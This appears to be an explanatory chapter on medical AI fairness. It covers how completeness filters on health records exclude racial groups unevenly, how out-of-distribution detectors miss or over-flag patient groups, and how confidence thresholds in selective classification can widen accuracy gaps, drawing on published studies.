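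You can't tell from a real health record what is missing from it. *Mining for Equitable Health* (2023), by Emily Getzen, Qi Long and colleagues, therefore simulated the gaps by deleting different amounts of data from real records to mimic different levels of access to care. The researchers deleted related events together, because a person who never saw a doctor about diabetes has neither the diagnosis nor the insulin prescription. Models that predicted later hypertension and diabetes did worse for patients with poorer access, and the drop in performance was greater for Black patients than for white patients. Deleting related events together also reduced performance more than deleting events at random, so a developer who tests a model with random deletions will probably underestimate the harm.

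The simulation is good evidence of how such gaps affect predictions, but only counts of actual records can show how often Black patients' records have them.

### Race and ethnicity

The largest such count is in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, by Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025). They applied 19 filters, one at a time, to four databases covering about 12 million patients: those of the medical centres Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Columbia in New York, the US research programme All of Us, and UK Biobank. Many of the filters were completeness rules, such as requiring at least one diagnosis on file or at least two years of observation, and others were age limits.

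At Cedars-Sinai, Black patients lost significantly more records than white patients on 16 of the 19 filters. At Columbia, American Indian and Alaska Native patients fared worst on 18 filters, and Black patients fared second worst on 16. Black participants also lost the most records in UK Biobank, though they numbered only 3,552 out of half a million.

These comparisons don't adjust for age or health, so they can't separate poor access to care from a difference in age between the groups. A younger group will fail a filter for people over 65 more often, however good its care is. The tests also measure statistical significance, which even a tiny difference can reach in a database of millions, so the count of 16 of 19 filters doesn't show how large any gap is.

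The pattern also varied by dataset. At Cedars-Sinai, the group with the most complete records changed from filter to filter and was sometimes Asian or American Indian patients. At Columbia, 10 filters affected non-Hispanic patients worse than Hispanic patients. In All of Us, which set out to recruit people whom medical research usually misses, most groups lost records at similar rates. But those rates cover only people who had signed up for research, and Acitores Cortina and colleagues had first excluded the 30% of participants with no health records.

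Losses at both medical centres were heaviest among patients with no recorded race or ethnicity. Race was unknown for 36% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 60% at Columbia. The hospitals probably saw these patients only once or twice. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording*, a study of 25 million English primary care records, reports that patients with more clinical contacts are more likely to have an ethnicity on file. Hospitals also record ethnicity more completely for patients who die there than for those they discharge. Results broken down by race therefore leave out many of the least complete records.

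Among patients already admitted to intensive care, the differences are much smaller. MIMIC-III includes 23,426 adults who had a tube in an artery for close monitoring. In the first 24 hours, staff recorded blood pressure an average of 34.2 times for white patients, 32.8 times for Black patients and 32.4 times for Hispanic patients, after adjustment for severity of illness and other characteristics. These gaps of 4–5% are statistically significant, but no completeness check would detect them, because every patient has dozens of readings.

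A gap matters more for a test that staff run only two or three times a day, such as haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. White patients averaged 2.75 haematocrit measurements, Black patients 2.49 and Hispanic patients 2.48. Most other laboratory tests showed no consistent difference by race or ethnicity. Age made a clearer difference. Staff took the temperature of patients over 65 about 12 times in the first day, compared with about 10 times for patients aged 18 to 30, but they ordered fewer laboratory tests for older patients. A filter would therefore favour older patients if it counted vital signs and younger patients if it counted blood tests.

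In one experiment on missing entries in the problem list (the running list of a patient's conditions), the effect on a prediction model differed only marginally by race. Together with the intensive care figures, this suggests that unequal gaps in records don't always lead to unequal predictions.

### One set of patients, filtered 64 ways

Most of these studies apply one rule at a time. A real dataset has usually passed through several, and another analyst might have chosen each one differently. The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) pools health records from more than 70 US institutions. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026) started with about 22 million N3C patients and prepared data for a single task, predicting which adults hospitalized with COVID-19 would die in hospital.

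They began with four choices:

- whether to identify COVID-19 by a positive laboratory test or by diagnosis codes;
- whether to find hospital stays by searching the labels of visits or by using a variable that N3C supplies;
- whether a positive test could come up to 7 days before admission or up to 10;
- whether to drop records with no exact time of admission.

Four choices with two options each give 16 versions of the dataset, or cohorts. Two more choices, whether to drop records without a provider identifier and whether to drop records without a location identifier, bring the total to 64.

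All of these are reasonable. For example, the models used data from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital, which can be measured exactly only if the record has an exact admission time. An analyst who keeps records without one has to estimate the window from dates, so it runs from midnight to midnight.

Haghighathoseini and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each cohort, tested each model on all the cohorts, and analysed which filtering choices best explained the differences in AUROC. Among the 16 cohorts, the admission-time filter mattered most. Among the 64, it still mattered, and the provider filter also had a strong influence. The ranking varied with the kind of model. It is a little uncertain whether the provider filter or the location filter had the strong influence, because the results section gives the provider filter the letter that the methods section assigned to the location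 filter, though the abstract and the discussion both name the provider.

The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC for each group of patients across the 64 cohorts.

| Patients | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68–78% | 67–85% | 59–90% |
| Women | 70–80% | 69–87% | 60–91% |
| White | 68–75% | 66–82% | 57–86% |
| Black | 69–78% | 68–86% | 61–90% |
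| Asian | 71–81% | 66–93% | 50–97% |
| Hispanic | 71–81% | 70–91% | 62–93% |
| Non-Hispanic | 68–77% | 66–83% | 59–88% |

Random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, were much more sensitive to the filtering than logistic regression. For Asian patients, gradient boosting's performance ranged from no better than guessing to nearly perfect, depending on the cohorts used for training and testing. For white patients, it ranged from 57% to 86%.

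White patients have the lowest top score in every column, so the table doesn't support a simple pattern of worse predictions for minority patients. The groups differ in how far the score moves, but some of that difference may be chance, since small groups give unstable estimates. The paper has no confidence intervals because resampling data on this scale was too demanding for the computing environment. An AUROC of zero for some Native Hawaiian and multiracial groups means only that the cohort contained no such patients to test.

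Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The 64 cohorts should include the original 16, so the best score over the 64 should be at least as high. Yet for all patients together, the random forest's best score was 84% over the 16 cohorts and 78% over the 64. The broad finding that filtering choices affect the results is more reliable than any single entry in the table.

The cohorts also differed significantly in age, sex, race, ethnicity, state, length of stay and survival. The patients a filter drops may therefore be more or less likely to die than those it keeps, though with this many records even a very small difference would be statistically significant.

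The study filtered research data after the patients had left hospital or died. It shows which patients an analyst would drop and how a model's measured performance would change. A filter in a working hospital could behave quite differently, because staff know when a patient arrived even if the copy of the record sent to N3C has only the date. The missing time probably reflects a hospital's software more than anything about the patient, so the same rule might divert almost nobody during care.

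N3C, unlike the developer's records in the two-clinics example, includes outcomes for patients a filter would drop, so an analyst can compare their death rate with that of the patients the filter would keep.

### What a completeness rule selects for

"Complete" has no fixed meaning for health records. Weiskopf, Hripcsak and Swaminathan proposed four definitions in 2013. A record could count as complete if it contains the required item, covers all the relevant types of data, has enough entries over time, or holds enough to predict an outcome. They found that the share of complete records depended heavily on the definition, and that different definitions picked out different patients. For example, a patient with one cholesterol result could meet the first definition but might fail the third if it required a result every year.

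Filters that require different data often exclude the same patients. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, applied 16 filters in every possible combination to the records of 12 million patients at seven health systems. Of all patients, 35.0% had a diagnosis on file, compared with 90.9% of those with at least one medication. Records with one kind of data tend to have the others, so a filter that requires a single field may already exclude most of the people a stricter filter would exclude.

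Weber and colleagues also ran the filters on a separate insurance database of 7 million members. An insurer receives claims from every clinic a member uses, so a record with few entries may accurately reflect that the member needed little care. Most of the filters selected a group that was older and included more women, and they could remove a large share of members even though their data were complete.

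A clinic's estimate of how many children are obese can be sound even if many of them have no recorded height or weight. *Inverse-probability weighting and multiple imputation for evaluating selection bias* tested whether missing heights and weights had distorted estimates of children's weight status, and found no significant bias at ages 6 to 9 or 10 to 14. But a child with no recorded weight still can't pass a filter that requires one.

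How many people a rule excludes also depends on the institution. These are the shares of patients who passed four of the filters that Acitores Cortina and colleagues applied:

| Rule | Cedars-Sinai | Columbia | All of Us | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diagnosis | 41% | 72% | 89% | 93% |
| At least one outpatient visit | 73% | 41% | nearly 100% | 46% |
| Address or postcode on file | 45% | 57% | nearly 100% | 30% |
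| Six years of observation | 18% | 44% | 1% | 43% |

Requiring a diagnosis would exclude more than half the patients at Cedars-Sinai and about a quarter at Columbia. Requiring an outpatient visit would exclude a larger share at Columbia than at Cedars-Sinai. The two centres evidently record different things or serve people who use them differently, since nothing suggests that people in Los Angeles have fewer illnesses and see more doctors. All of Us has addresses for nearly all its participants but six years of observation for almost none, probably because of how the programme collects its data.

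*Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* adds some local causes of incomplete records. An organisation will see more of each patient's care if it offers a full range of services, and less if it has several competitors nearby. Its reputation also affects how much it sees. The paper suggests selecting patients who get their primary care from the organisation, since their records are likely to be fuller, but warns that choosing the fullest records tends to over-select less healthy people.

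Differences between countries can be just as large. *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* studied patients with osteoarthritis, a disease of the joints, in Australia and Canada. A rule requiring a body mass index from the past year would have excluded 68% of the Australians and 55% of the Canadians. A rule requiring a date for each diagnosis of high blood pressure would have excluded 9.5% of the Australians and almost none of the Canadians. Belgian hospitals also differ in how consistently they record height and weight, partly because of their systems' default settings, according to research cited by Gurupur and colleagues.

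A filter that requires blood gas results selects people in crisis, and one that requires cholesterol results selects people who go to check-ups. Requiring a long observation period favours patients who stay with one provider, and requiring a time stamp may favour hospitals whose software exports it. A developer can't assume that any of these rules will have the same effect at another hospital without counting again. Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the size of each racial and ethnic group before and after filtering. A clinic could run the same count on its own patients before switching a filter on, although Columbia's records lacked race for six patients in ten.

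## Out-of-distribution detectors: whom they miss and whom they flag

Once a second blood test has completed Joan's record, the surgery could still run an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on it. The detector could accept the record when Joan is unlike anyone in the training data, so that her score means little, or reject it when the model would have worked. Researchers have found both errors, sometimes in closely related methods.

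### From a record to a decision

A detector computes a novelty score f(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold λ:

divert x if f(x) ≥ λ, and accept it otherwise.

Detectors differ mainly in how they compute f. The simplest method takes it from the prediction model's own output. The last layer of a classifier produces one number, a logit, for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%:

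p(c | x) = exp(logit of c) / (sum of exp(logit) over all answers).

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, and the novelty score is

f(x) = 1 − (the largest p(c | x) over all answers c).

Suppose a skin classifier chooses between eczema, acne and psoriasis. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give eczema a probability of 94%, so the photograph gets a novelty score of 0.06. Logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give eczema only 40%, and the score rises to 0.60. The method assumes that a classifier will be less confident about kinds of input that were not in its training data.

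The Mahalanobis distance uses the model's features instead, the list of numbers e(x) that a network computes just before the logits. For each answer c, the designer works out the average features μ_c of the training cases. The designer also estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which holds how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest average:

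f(x) = the smallest value, over all answers c, of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

The Σ⁻¹ in the middle makes the distance larger for unusual combinations of features. If the only features are height and weight, with a correlation of 0.8 in the training data, someone two standard deviations above average on both gets a distance of 4.4. Someone equally tall but two standard deviations below average in weight gets 40. Checking each feature separately would treat these two people alike, though very few tall people are that light.

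A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from the input to, say, the tenth-closest training case. It makes no assumption about how the data are distributed.

Reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between a record and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short code and then rebuilds an approximation of the record from it. The autoencoder trains on ordinary records and learns to rebuild their common patterns, so a record with an unfamiliar pattern should score high. Autoencoders are density methods, which model the training data rather than the prediction task. Another density method, the normalizing flow, directly estimates how probable each record is.

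Designers often set the threshold λ using cases like those in the training data. To let 95% of these ordinary cases pass, they choose the score that only 5% of them exceed. How many foreign cases then get through depends on f. When Li and colleagues set thresholds this way for 14 image classifiers, scores computed from the logits let through more than 60% of foreign images on average.

In a hypothetical clinic with 10,000 patients, 100 are unlike the training data. A detector diverts 40 of those 100 and, at the same setting, 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. More than nine in ten of the people it diverts are therefore ordinary patients.

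These scores all need a value in every field, so before Joan's second test, nobody could have computed a distance for her record without first filling in her missing cholesterol value. Using an average would have made that value look as ordinary as possible, so the detector would probably have been less likely to flag her record.

### Tests on intensive-care records

Most research on detectors uses photographs of everyday things. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested detectors on medical records from MIMIC-III and from eICU, a database covering many US hospitals. They trained models on the first 48 hours of a patient's intensive care stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Nearly all the models predicted death well, with an AUROC of 82–85%.

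Ulmer and colleagues then tested whether the models' uncertainty would pick out unfamiliar patients. Medical professionals helped them choose groups that a hospital might start to see, such as newborns, patients of one ethnicity, emergency admissions, or people with epilepsy or kidney failure. They removed one group at a time from the training data and brought it back for the test. No method could reliably tell the returning patients from the familiar ones, except when the group was newborns, who differed from the training patients on more features than any other group. The two density methods also struggled, though less badly.

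Another test multiplied the values in one randomly chosen field by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For most of the models, the AUROC fell as the values became more extreme, even though such values should be easier to detect. It dropped far below the 50% expected from guessing because these models were more confident about the corrupted records than about the real ones.

Logistic regression, a simple model, shows how this can happen. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If heart rate is the only input and its weight is 0.02, a rate of 80 gives a total of 1.6 and a probability of 83%. If someone types 8,000 by mistake, the total is 160 and the probability is almost 100%. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) mapped this effect in neural networks. In two common designs, confidence grew with distance from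 the training data. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, it grew only in some directions.

The density methods detected the corrupted values, as did two of the other models, one of which predicted death poorly. A simple rule that rejects any heart rate above 300 would also have caught the typing mistake, without missing any patients.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran a larger comparison on eICU and MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They tried 7 density methods and 17 scores computed from a prediction model, testing each score with three kinds of network. For far-OOD tests, they trained on one database and tried to detect patients from the other. For near-OOD tests, they split a single database by age, ethnicity or type of care unit and trained on one part. The table shows the best AUROC any method reached.

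| Training data | Patients to detect | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| eICU | Everyone in MIMIC-IV | 100% |
| MIMIC-IV | Everyone in eICU | 99.8% |
| MIMIC-IV, heart and vascular unit | Other care units | 79.7% |
| eICU, white patients | Other ethnic groups | 61.1% |
| MIMIC-IV, patients over 70 | Everyone else | 57.0% |
| eICU, patients over 70 | Everyone else | 51.7% |

Even these figures overstate how well the detectors would work in a clinic, because they show the best of dozens of combinations, chosen after the results were known. A clinic has to choose one in advance. The normalizing flow that reached 100% in the top row scored 31.8% on the care-unit test, much worse than guessing. Maximum softmax probability, applied to the simplest network trained on MIMIC-IV, scored 13.4% at picking out eICU patients, because the network was usually more confident about them than about patients like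 those it had trained on.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the age and ethnicity results may be poor because the groups' records overlap. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because even when they multiplied single values by 10, which makes a clear difference, the best AUROC was only 84.4% in eICU and 78.4% in MIMIC-IV.

The perfect score in the top row also isn't entirely reassuring, because the same detector, installed at a hospital in front of a model trained on eICU, might send every patient to the fallback pathway. Ulmer and colleagues plotted their two databases together and found almost no overlap, so a detector can separate them easily. That doesn't establish that a model trained on one would predict badly for patients in the other.

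The 2023 comparison has another limit that matters for people like Joan. Azizmalayeri and colleagues chose features that hospitals record for most patients and removed every patient who still had a missing value. Ulmer and colleagues kept such patients and filled the gaps with averages.

Detectors do better when the difference is medical. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) trained density methods on patients' last day in an Amsterdam intensive care unit, when most were well enough to leave. The normalizing flow detected patients on drugs that support blood pressure or the heart with an AUROC of 97–98%, and patients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19 with an AUROC above 90%. It also gave high scores to patients on ventilators, though no field in the data recorded ventilation directly. Ventilated patients' other measurements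 are different enough for a detector to pick them out, but those of a 65-year-old and a 75-year-old in intensive care may not differ enough to tell them apart.

### What a novelty score measures

Both comparisons are several years old, and newer methods may do better on records. Li and colleagues doubt that better versions of the same scores will solve the problem, because the scores don't measure whether a case comes from a different population. Maximum softmax probability measures how sure a classifier is of its chosen label. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the training cases in features the network learned for another task.

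Li and colleagues tested how much a network's features limit detection by giving a simple classifier examples of both ordinary and foreign images, an advantage no real detector has. The classifier still made mistakes because some foreign images had the same features as ordinary ones. This error was more than 5% on a hard set of images even with the largest network they tried, and no choice of score could remove it.

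A second problem is that most features are irrelevant to the difference a detector needs to find. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions among the features, detection by Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that best revealed one kind of foreign image made the detector worse at finding other kinds, so a designer would need to know in advance how the unusual cases will differ from ordinary ones.

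Density methods avoid the prediction task but can still measure the wrong thing, as Li and colleagues show with a simple case. Suppose that a blood value in the training hospital follows a bell curve around 0, and that another hospital's machine reads two standard deviations too high, so its values follow the same curve around 2. A perfect model of the training data assigns +2 and −2 the same low probability, so a detector gives them the same novelty score. But if the two hospitals send equal numbers of patients, a reading of +2 is about 7 times as likely to come from the other hospital as from the training hospital, while a reading of −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the training hospital. The detector will stop readings of +2 and −2 at the same rate, though only +2 is evidence of the other machine.

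Another idea is to show the model some foreign cases during training. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognized bottles and cans as foreign, since they resemble cups, but failed to recognize hamsters and mice as foreign. A related method they used, which trains the model to be unsure about foreign images, reduced its accuracy on noisy or altered versions of ordinary images by more than 10%.

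Training on example outliers works better when later outliers resemble them. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, built a classifier for the 26 most common skin conditions in a set of cases from 17 clinics and wanted it to recognize when a patient had one of 199 rarer conditions instead. Without any rare conditions in training, maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 72.1%. With 68 rare conditions in training and a method that gave each its own label, the AUROC rose to 79.4%, even though the test used rare conditions that the model had not seen. The test cases still resembled the training cases, since all were photographs of skin taken at the same clinics in the same way.

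Roy and colleagues also found the Mahalanobis distance, at 68.1%, did worse than maximum softmax probability. Their network had 512 features, so the covariance matrix had 262,144 entries, and they think some conditions had too few cases to estimate it well.

More recent results fit Li and colleagues' argument, though they come from images and may not carry over to health records. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared 16 existing scores on five pairings of network and image dataset and found none that was reliably best. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 83.6% on one network and 44.8% on another that classified the same photographs. Their own method combines the classifier's confidence with a signal from the part of the features that the classifier ignores when it scores its chosen class. In ordinary images, this part tends to point in a direction typical of the class. The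 method had the highest average AUROC, 84.9%, and came first in three of the five settings, but it would still miss many unfamiliar images.

*CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both how easily a detector can spot a change and how much the change harms predictions. The team used CT scans from 2,366 people with head and neck cancer to train models that estimate when a patient will die or the cancer will return. Scans with a different setting, such as thicker slices or a longer exposure, were the out-of-distribution cases. Nine existing detectors averaged between 41% and 55%, so most were close to guessing or worse. A score designed for survival models averaged 56–59%.

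How easily a change was detected did not reliably indicate how much harm it did. With a different exposure time, the survival score separated the scans about equally well whether the model predicted death (62%) or the cancer's spread to distant parts of the body (65%). But the models' ability to rank patients by risk, measured on a scale where 50% is guessing, fell by 4 points for death and by 30 points, from 89% to 59%, for distant spread. Across all 16 combinations of setting and outcome, the correlation between detection and harm was 0.26. The test sets had only 100 patients each, and distant spread occurred in about one patient in eight, so the size of any single drop is uncertain.

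### Why small groups get high scores

A detector can also stop people whom the model would have served well. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021), in *FAIROD*, explain why this happens more often to small groups. Training an autoencoder minimizes its total reconstruction error over all records. If a group makes up 5% of the records, lowering the error by one unit for each record outside the group reduces the total as much as lowering it by 19 units for each record inside it. The autoencoder therefore uses most of its limited capacity to learn the majority's patterns, and members of the small group get higher novelty scores because there are few of them.

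Shekhar and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size, then made one progressively smaller without changing what its members were like. As the group shrank, its scores rose and the detector flagged its members comparatively more often. Leaving race or sex out of the data doesn't prevent this, because other fields, such as postcode, often carry the same information.

They also built a detector designed to flag all groups at the same rate while preserving the order of scores within each group. On six datasets, each with one group four times the size of the other, it found the true outliers about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Much of the extra flagging of the smaller groups had therefore not improved accuracy. Four of the datasets were real, covering income, credit, tweets and online advertisements, but none was medical.

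Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, used three large collections of chest X-rays to measure how a group's share of the training data affects a detector's performance for that group. The detectors looked for disease and were not input filters. They learned only from healthy X-rays, then flagged any image that looked different. A false flag in this study is a healthy person marked as possibly ill, but it has the same cause as a false flag in an input filter, a score that rises with unfamiliarity.

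The researchers kept the number of training images fixed and varied the share from each group between 0% and 100%. They scored each group by combining the detector's success at finding disease in all patients with its false flags among that group's healthy members. The score rose almost in a straight line with the group's share s:

score at share s ≈ score at 0% + s × (score at 100% − score at 0%).

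The detector's score for women rose by about 9 points as their share of the training data went from none to all, and its score for men rose by 5 as theirs did. Training the detector at these two extremes is enough to predict its score for any mixture in between, and the predictions were off by about half a percentage point on average. The relation between share and score was weaker for race, especially for white patients.

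Training on equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal scores in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, where men scored 71% and women 60%. In the other two collections, the scores for men and women were closest when 70% or 80% of the training images were of women. Balanced training also left age gaps, which favoured older patients in two collections and younger patients in the third, but Black and white patients did not differ significantly. When the training data kept the hospital's own mix of patients, older women fared worst, with a gap between men and women of 8.5 points among older patients and 4.2 among younger ones.

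Some groups may be harder to model, and the diagnostic labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports, may be less accurate for some patients. Meissen and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Collecting more images from a group should help, but it won't necessarily close the gap.

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) found a similar effect in 130,486 photographs of the retina. They compared whole batches of images to test whether software could warn a manufacturer that a product's patients had changed. About 69% of the images came from Latin American patients. The best method needed 2,000 training images to detect reliably that a batch contained only Latin American patients, and the other two methods never detected this reliably. When a batch contained only patients from a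 single minority group in the collection (white, African or Asian), two of the methods needed 100 to 500 training images. Koch and colleagues think that a shift toward a rare group resembles a shift to images from outside the training data.

A test of this kind cannot act as an input filter because it evaluates hundreds of images together. Koch and colleagues point out that no single image in a batch from a known group has to be unusual. A detector that checks one image at a time is therefore poorly suited to picking up a change in a clinic's patients, even when a batch test picks it up immediately.

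The skin study by Roy and colleagues appears to contradict all this. Their final detector, which combined five models, separated common from rare conditions with an AUROC of 94.3% in people with dark brown or black skin, compared with 82.9% in people with white skin. The data included few people with dark skin, so one might have expected a detector that penalized rarity to do worse for them.

The result rests on 46 people, 28 with common conditions and 18 with rare ones. The margin of error is about eight points either way by a standard approximation, and Roy and colleagues warn against firm conclusions. Their AUROC also hides the problem that Meissen and colleagues describe, because it compares people with dark skin only with each other. If the detector gave all of them higher novelty scores than everyone else, this AUROC would not change, but a single threshold for all patients would divert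 more of them. When Meissen and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each group, it did not show the disparities that were clear in the false flags.

### Misses and false flags in the same group

Suppose a health centre has 10,000 patients, 500 of whom belong to a small group, and its detector flags 500 people. If 200 of the people flagged are from the small group, the detector has flagged 40% of that group and 3.2% of everyone else (300 of 9,500). Coverage, the share of patients not flagged, is 95% overall but 60% in the small group.

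How much the flags help depends on how often the AI system is wrong for the group. If it is wrong for 5% of patients in every group, diverting those 200 people prevents about 10 wrong answers and withholds about 190 right ones. If it is wrong for 30% of the small group, and equally often among those flagged and those accepted, diverting the 200 prevents 60 wrong answers. The other 300 still pass the filter, and 90 of them get a wrong answer, so the detector misses most of the errors in the group even though it flags the group more than ten times as often as everyone else.

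The weak results on intensive-care records are compatible with unequal flagging for a similar reason. An AUROC can be converted into a flagging rate if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. With a threshold that diverts 5% of the familiar patients, the best AUROCs found by Azizmalayeri and colleagues would mean roughly the following:

| Unfamiliar patients | Best AUROC | Share diverted |
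|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 or under (eICU) | 51.7% | 6% |
| Other ethnic groups (eICU) | 61.1% | 11% |
| Other care units (MIMIC-IV) | 79.7% | 32% |
| The other database (tested on eICU patients) | 99.8% | 99% |

In the ethnicity row, the detector misses 89% of the patients it was meant to find. Used as a filter, it would still divert those patients about twice as often as white patients. The difference would probably be smaller in a working system, because the test excluded the other ethnic groups from training entirely.

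Whether a detector more often misses unfamiliar groups or flags them depends largely on the kind of data. Heart rates and blood pressures overlap so much between people of different ages or ethnic groups that a detector can barely distinguish the groups and accepts nearly everyone. An X-ray shows anatomical differences between men and women, so a detector trained mostly on one sex can score the other as unusual. Treatment and illness can make patients stand out even in ordinary records, as happened with the ventilated patients in Amsterdam.

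Researchers also judge the same flag differently. If a detector trained only on white patients flags a Black patient, Azizmalayeri and colleagues count it as a success because the patient comes from outside the training data. Shekhar and colleagues would consider a higher flagging rate for Black patients unjust unless those patients were more likely to be the cases the detector was looking for. Neither benchmark measured whether the AI system makes more mistakes on such patients, which is what matters for an input filter.

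Koch and colleagues measured how their retina classifier performed in different patient groups. It looked for diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a specialist, and it caught 66% of such cases in Latin American patients, who made up most of the training data. It caught 50% in Native American patients, who supplied 1% of the images, though that figure comes from a test set of only 261 images. It caught 79% in Indian patients, who supplied 5%. A filter that diverted people because their group was rare would have kept the classifier from being used on both the group in which it caught the smallest share of cases and the group in which it caught the largest.

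## Filtering by the model's own confidence

The retina classifier did worst on one rare group of patients and best on another, so rarity predicted its mistakes poorly. A designer can instead filter by the model's own confidence. In selective classification, the model answers only when its confidence, usually the probability it gives its chosen answer, reaches a threshold t, and otherwise abstains.

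Raising t lowers coverage and should raise selective accuracy, the share of right answers among accepted cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the best trade-off a model could reach. If a model is right in 80% of cases and every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, it can answer 80% of cases without a mistake. At 90% coverage it has to accept some wrong answers, so its accuracy is at most 80/90, or about 89%. Real models fall short of this because some of their wrong answers have higher confidence than some of their right ones.

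### The margin

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, combine confidence and correctness in one number, the margin m. For a right answer, the margin equals the confidence. For a wrong answer, it equals the confidence with a minus sign. When there are two possible answers, they define confidence as

½ log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the model gives its chosen answer. Confidence is 0 when p is 50%, about 1.1 when p is 90% and about 2.3 when p is 99%, so a wrong answer with a probability of 99% has a margin of −2.3. A threshold t accepts every case with a margin of at least t or at most −t, and only the first kind are right:

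selective accuracy = P(m ≥ t) / P(|m| ≥ t).

Suppose an AI system reads scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom belong to a small group. Without a confidence threshold, it is right for 60 patients in the group and wrong for 40. With a threshold, it answers for only 50 of them and is right for 20. The share of the group it answers correctly, P(m ≥ t), is then 20%, and the share it answers at all, P(|m| ≥ t), is 50%, so its accuracy on the group's answered cases falls from 60% to 40%.

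| Patients | Right / wrong, no threshold | Accuracy | Right / wrong, with threshold | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 60 / 40 | 60% | 20 / 30 | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 810 / 90 | 90% | 630 / 20 | 97% | 72% |
| All | 870 / 130 | 87% | 650 / 50 | 93% | 70% |

The threshold hasn't changed any answer, and it has reduced the number of wrong answers in the small group from 40 to 30. But 40 of the 60 patients with a right answer no longer receive it. The clinic may also now tell its doctors that accepted answers are 93% accurate, although most accepted answers in this group are wrong.

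A completeness check harms people mainly by withholding an answer, as it did with Joan, but a confidence threshold can also harm a group by letting wrong answers through. In the example, the threshold withholds a correct answer from 40 patients and lets through a wrong one for 30 others, whose doctors have been told to trust it.

### Five datasets with misleading shortcuts

Jones and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They used five datasets, each with a shortcut that gives the right answer for most examples. One was a collection of celebrity faces in which only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. A model that judges hair colour partly by sex does well on average and badly on blond men. The other datasets linked bird types with backgrounds, toxic comments with mentions of Christianity, the logical relation between two sentences with negation words, and fluid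 around the lung with medical devices visible on the X-ray.

As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy often did not benefit. In the celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell, so the more confident the model was about a person in the group, the more likely it was to be wrong. For the birds, comments and X-rays, the group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. For the sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage fell to half, but the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

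Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray, so a model can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. It then tends to do worst on patients who have fluid but no device, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed or treated. Jones and colleagues deliberately strengthened this shortcut by choosing training images so that fluid and devices went together in 90% of them. The effect may be weaker in an ordinary hospital's data.

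They also compared each threshold with a hypothetical rule that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. This is a modest standard of fairness, since the rule does nothing special to help the group with the lowest accuracy. The real thresholds still did substantially worse for that group.

### Why a threshold can hurt one group and help another

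Suppose the margins in a group follow a bell curve centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The model is right 69% of the time, and a threshold of 1 raises that to 82%, because it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. In a second group, where the curve is centred on −0.5, the model is right 31% of the time, and the same threshold lowers that to 18%. The threshold keeps 38% of cases in both groups, so a clinic that compared only coverage would see no difference.

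Jones and colleagues proved that, for any symmetric distribution that is left-log-concave, a higher threshold never lowers accuracy in a group that starts at 50% or above, and never raises it in a group that starts below 50%. Left-log-concave means that, moving left from the average, each step removes at least as large a share of the remaining cases as the step before. Bell curves have this property.

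The small group in the scan example started at 60%, so no curve of this kind could produce its fall to 40%. A fall like that requires a lopsided distribution with a long tail of confident mistakes, which the theorem does not cover. The distributions for the lowest-accuracy groups in the bird and X-ray data were skewed in this direction. The models were right about these groups more than half the time, but as the threshold increased, accuracy first rose and then fell.

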